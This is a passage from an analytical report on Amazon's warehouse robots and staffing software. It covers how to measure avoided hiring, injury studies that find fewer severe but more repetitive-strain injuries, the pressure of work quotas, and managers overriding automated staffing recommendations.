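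Companies that bought robots in the firm-level studies might have grown anyway, because successful companies are more likely to buy them, as the Spanish study found. All four studies are also about manufacturing or robots used mainly there. Factories can often export their products, but warehouses have to be fairly near their customers, so automating warehouses may shift less work between countries and more between neighbouring shops and warehouses.

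### Observations that would narrow the estimate

The most useful figure would be hours of work per item shipped, for each type of building. It should include temporary staff, maintenance crews and the people who handle items the robots don't, because moving work from one group to another would otherwise look like a reduction in labor. Amazon can calculate this from the records it needs to plan shifts. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of a rise in staff at a site such as Tracy comes from higher volume.

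Comparing warehouses that receive robots with similar ones that receive them later gives a better estimate than a before-and-after figure for one warehouse, because software and layouts improve too. Suppose hours per thousand items fall from 30 to 21 in the first group and, over the same period, from 30 to 27 in the second. The robots then account for about 6 of the 9 hours saved, and the other 3 would probably have been saved anyway. The comparison would be more reliable if Amazon chose the order of installation at random, because managers might otherwise send robots first to the buildings where they expect the largest savings.

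To separate avoided hiring from the other effects, researchers would need to know how many people were hired, were dismissed or quit, and how many vacancies managers decided not to fill. Amazon hires many people for the holidays (it planned for 250,000 seasonal workers in the United States in 2025), so the counts should come from the same months each year. American employers normally have to give public notice of mass layoffs, but no such rule covers jobs they never advertise.

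The leaked projections can also be checked as their dates arrive. If Amazon's American volume rises by a fifth by the end of 2027 and its warehouse workforce stays level, labour per item will have fallen by about 17%. That would be consistent with avoiding 160,000 hires, though it wouldn't prove that robots were the reason. If the workforce grows almost as fast as volume, the robotics team was too optimistic. Shreveport can be checked earlier. According to the documents, the additional robots there in 2026 were expected to bring staffing down to about half of what older methods would require.

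To estimate the effect beyond Amazon, economists would have to track employment at competing warehouses and shops, and compare the areas that Amazon serves from robotic warehouses with those it serves from older buildings. They would also need to track pay and hours, because a region could keep the same number of people in work while many of them moved from full-time jobs in shops to part-time shifts in a warehouse.

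## Judging what happens to the work that remains

Even if a warehouse keeps all its jobs when robots arrive, the work can become very different. Where mobile robots bring the shelves, a worker stands at a station, takes out an item, scans it and puts it in its assigned place. Spider's Web points out that this spares people kilometres of walking and much of the heavy carrying. This setup also removes some of the natural pauses between tasks, since the robots bring the next products.

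### From the station to a technical job

At Tracy, people who used to sort packages now monitor the robots, clear stoppages and check that the machines handle goods correctly, according to Stenlund. Some have gone on to technical training in maintenance and robotics. IBTimes UK writes more generally that automation is creating technical roles there, but the term can cover jobs as different as freeing jammed packages, which is still warehouse work, and maintenance, a trade that other employers will pay for.

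A few people have gained a lot from the change. Newswav's *Amazon Optimus Prime!* describes Neisha Cruz, who moved from picking items by hand to supervising robots at a computer and now earns 2.5 times as much. Aaron Martin, who demonstrated a robotic arm to reporters in 41NBC's *Inside Amazon’s robot-powered future*, was stocking warehouse bins four years earlier. These cases don't show how common such moves are, because reporters tend to meet the people for whom they worked out.

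Stenlund says Amazon's newer fulfilment centres have about 30% more skilled jobs in engineering, maintenance and reliability. How much that helps depends on how many there were before. Suppose an older warehouse employs 2,000 people, 100 of them in skilled jobs. A newer one that is 25% more productive would need 1,600 people for the same volume, 130 of them in skilled jobs. That is 30 more skilled jobs and 430 fewer other jobs, so even if Amazon trained everyone who would have worked at the older stations, most of them could not become technicians.

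Amazon says it has helped more than 700,000 employees gain new skills since 2019. That total covers many kinds of course, so it isn't a count of new technicians. The most relevant programme is an apprenticeship in mechatronics and robotics, which combines classroom teaching with paid work on the machines. A more useful measure would be the share of a site's pickers and sorters who hold a technical job two years after robots arrive, along with the share who have left.

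Ordinary pay matters more to most workers than technical careers do. In the example above, if 30 people moved into jobs that paid 50% more, average pay in the building would rise by only about 1%. In September 2026 Amazon raised the minimum starting pay of its full-time core operations employees in the United States to $20 an hour and the average to nearly $24 (Madan, 2026, *Amazon raises minimum starting pay for full-time core operations employees to $20/hour*).

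### Fewer severe injuries and more strains

The most detailed research on injuries is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by three business professors, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023). The title refers to an old television comedy in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The labour-relations journal *ILR Review* published the study in April 2025, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026).

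Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that the professors used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020 to compare fulfilment centres that had robots with traditional ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, mostly sprains, strains and problems from repeated movements, often put people on lighter duties but did not keep them at home. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

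If machines take over the lifting and the long walks, severe injuries should fall, as they did. To explain the rise in non-severe injuries, the professors looked at busy periods. These injuries climbed further at robotic warehouses around Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays. The building and its robots are the same in a sale week as in the week before, so fixed features of the site can't explain this further increase. Overtime and temporary staff could explain some of it. Burtch and colleagues conclude that the faster pace accounts for at least part of the rise.

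They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's employer, quotes people at robotic sites who called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older centres. But they also described much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the usual pick rate. Some said they burned out, and others said they "zone out". People who post about their jobs aren't a random sample of the workforce, but the posts suggest how one building can have both fewer broken bones and more sore shoulders. A worker who picks 100 items an hour reaches for an item 900 times in nine hours. At three times the rate, the worker reaches 2,700 times, with less walking in between.

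### Why 77% and 40% do not make 37%

The change in total injuries depends on how common each type of injury was without robots, because the two percentages refer to different starting numbers. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that robots raise injuries by 37%. This table illustrates the effect with invented rates, given as injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, which American safety statistics treat as 200,000 hours of work.

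| | Severe | Non-severe | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A without robots | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | |
| Warehouse A with robots | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | down 7% |
| Warehouse B without robots | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | |
| Warehouse B with robots | 1.2 | 8.9 | 10.1 | up 44% |

With *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries at the start, the total falls only if 0.40 · *S* is greater than 0.77 · *N*. Severe injuries would have to start out more than about 1.9 times as common as non-severe ones.

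Even in the right total, a broken hip and a strained wrist count equally. Suppose a severe injury limits someone for 60 days and a non-severe one for 10. Warehouse B's days of limitation then fall from 170 to about 160, even though its injuries rise 44%. If a non-severe injury limits someone for 20 days instead, the total days rise from 220 to about 249. Repetitive injuries can become chronic without causing a day off, so counting lost workdays tends to understate them.

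The result also depends on whether injuries are counted per item or per shift. If people in Warehouse B handle twice as many items an hour once they have robots, injuries per item fall by 28%, but each worker's risk during a shift rises by 44%. Someone deciding whether to take the job needs to know the risk per shift.

### Why other reports disagree

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, reported in May 2021 and again in April 2022 that injury rates were higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at those without robots. It used the injury data that Amazon submits to the government, covering 2017 to 2020. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, the Center found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic warehouses in 2019, over 54% above the rate at sites without robots, which must therefore have been about 5.1.

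This finding and the 40% fall could both be true of the same warehouses, because "serious" has a different meaning here. The unions' count includes injuries that put someone on lighter duties as well as those that cause missed work. Burtch and colleagues put the light-duty cases in their non-severe group, where they found the 77% increase. If a fifth of the injuries at traditional warehouses caused missed work and the rest led to lighter duties, the combined increase would be 54% (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.54). The real mix may well have been different, and the two analyses don't cover exactly the same buildings and years.

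Amazon, however, reports fewer injuries at its robotic sites. In an Amazon article about research with MIT, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics cited company data for 2022 showing that these sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) and 18% fewer injuries that caused lost work time. The lower rate of lost-time injuries agrees with the professors' result on severe injuries. The lower number of recordable injuries conflicts with the unions' reports, but the year may matter, because Amazon could have improved its stations or training after 2020.

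Another likely cause is Amazon's choice of sites. If robots go mainly to buildings that handle small goods, while furniture and other bulky items stay in traditional ones, the traditional buildings will have more back injuries and crushed feet regardless of how the robots affect safety. Counting delivery stations, where people load heavy bags by hand, as sites without robots could change the comparison again. Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking injuries in the same building before and after robots arrive.

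Reveal, an American investigative newsroom, found in 2019 that the rate of serious injuries at Amazon's older warehouse in Tracy had nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2018. But that warehouse already had 3,000 robots in 2014, so their arrival cannot be the whole explanation. Higher targets and better record-keeping could have contributed. Fortune reported at the time that Amazon said it recorded injuries aggressively, which would make it look more dangerous than a company that overlooks minor cases.

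Amazon also says its warehouses are getting safer, and in March 2024 it announced a lower injury rate for 2023. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) describes a review of the data by the National Employment Law Project (2024), a worker advocacy group, which found that Amazon's rate was still the highest in the industry. Both claims can be correct, because Amazon's rate could fall and still be the highest. Comparing Amazon with the industry average can also understate the gap between Amazon and its competitors, because Amazon makes up so much of the industry. If Amazon employed half the workers in a group and had 6 injuries per 100 workers, against 3 at the other companies, the average would be 4.5. Amazon's rate would be twice its competitors' but only a third above the average.

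### Quotas and the pace of work

Two warehouses with the same robots can set very different targets. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's fulfilment workers, cites earlier research on warehouses that set a required pace and used handheld devices to measure each worker against it. A mobile robot adds to the pressure if it delivers the next shelf as soon as the worker finishes with the last. In an interview quoted by Wilkins, Greenwood said that automation used to take place away from workers, whereas these robots are close by and can "dictate the pace of work".

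A British Amazon worker told Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, that the robots "don't give you a chance to breathe sometimes". In February 2021 the Strategic Organizing Center, a union group, collected almost 1,000 responses from Amazon employees in an online survey. The respondents agreed that robots had sped up the work and forced them into quick, repetitive movements. A union group's survey will mostly attract people with complaints, so it is better evidence of the complaints themselves than of how many people share them.

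The US Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, investigated the question. The majority's report of December 2024 accuses Amazon of putting speed before safety, falsely claiming that workers have no quotas, and manipulating injury data to make its warehouses look safer. It draws on internal Amazon studies, including Project Soteria, which linked a faster pace to more injuries, and Project Elderwand, which linked the number of repeated movements at robotic picking stations to back injuries. Amazon rejected the report's conclusions and disputed the analysis in Soteria. The committee's majority was critical of Amazon, but the studies matter because Amazon's own staff did them, and their findings agree with what Burtch and colleagues found in the injury data.

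The popular figure for packages shipped per Amazon employee is not a useful measure of how fast people work. Newswav reports that it rose from about 175 in 2015 to nearly 3,870. This 22-fold increase doesn't mean employees work 22 times as fast, because Amazon left most deliveries to outside carriers in 2015 and has since taken over a large share of them itself.

### Software that moves workers between stations

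How hard it is to keep up at a station also depends on how many people work there. In June 2026 Business Insider reported on internal documents about Full Facility Load Balancing, software that Amazon is testing to help decide how many workers each area needs. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the software checks staffing levels about every three minutes and identifies workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, though each worker doesn't necessarily move that often.

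The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. At 2,000 hours per person, 7 million hours is the work of 3,500 full-time employees, or about 0.3% of Amazon's American workforce. Each saved hour would be worth about $27.60, which is plausible for average pay of nearly $24 plus taxes and benefits. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. If the savings are real, workers could have less idle time, less overtime or fewer shifts, which would affect their lives very differently.

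*Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026), published in August, describes managers who kept overriding a new staffing system. The article relies on a July Business Insider report about the same system. *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (Shopifreaks, 2026) identifies the software in that report as Full Facility Load Balancing and DOPLERS, a related program that works out staffing plans.

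The managers' objections, reported by IT之家, were mostly practical. They said the software took people away from urgent work and overreacted to short dips in the number of packages. One complained that its changes left packages circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time. Another asked whether it took into account that a very large, strong man could catch up on a backlog faster than a small woman of 67.

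Simple arithmetic supports the complaint about short dips. Suppose walking to another area and signing in takes four minutes, and so does coming back. Moving someone during a six-minute lull would take eight minutes, longer than the lull itself. During an hour-long lull, the same move would leave 52 minutes for work there. Software that checks every three minutes therefore also needs a good forecast of how long a lull will last, or a rule against moving people for small gains.

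Managers also had reasons to resist. According to the documents, some warehouses kept more staff than they needed and edited time records to hide hours. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change behaviour, and made enforcement its goal for 2026. When the company first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once, and a product manager turned it off within minutes. Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was incorrect, that it was testing the software at only a small number of American warehouses, and that managers still made the final decisions. That may describe the test accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to limit how far managers can depart from the software's advice.

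In spring 2019, Amazon told managers at a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow, a program that updated its staffing advice every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reports that AutoFlow at first overreacted to modest changes in demand, moving workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. The head of the shipping department thought his team did better without it. The program improved with time, so the complaints of 2026 may also describe an early version. But they also show that Amazon made the same kind of mistake again after seven years of experience.

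According to one of the leaked documents, Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow its recommendations. This is partly right, because when a manager overrules a recommendation, Amazon can't see what would have happened otherwise, just as it can't see the results of picks a robotic arm never tried. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, let managers overrule them on the others, and compare the packages processed per hour of work. It should also compare injuries over a longer period, because a plan that saves labour by keeping every station busy may remove the pauses that protect people's backs and wrists.

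The same software could make the work safer if Amazon designed it to. George Mason University's article recommends rotating people between tasks and setting realistic targets. A program that already decides who works where could count each person's hours of repetitive picking and move workers to other tasks before they reached a limit. It would have to make those moves even when they required more labour hours. OnLabor cites Thomas Kochan, a professor of industrial relations at MIT, who argues that companies should design technology and jobs together instead of choosing the technology first. For this software, that would mean asking station workers as well as their managers before deciding which recommendations to enforce.
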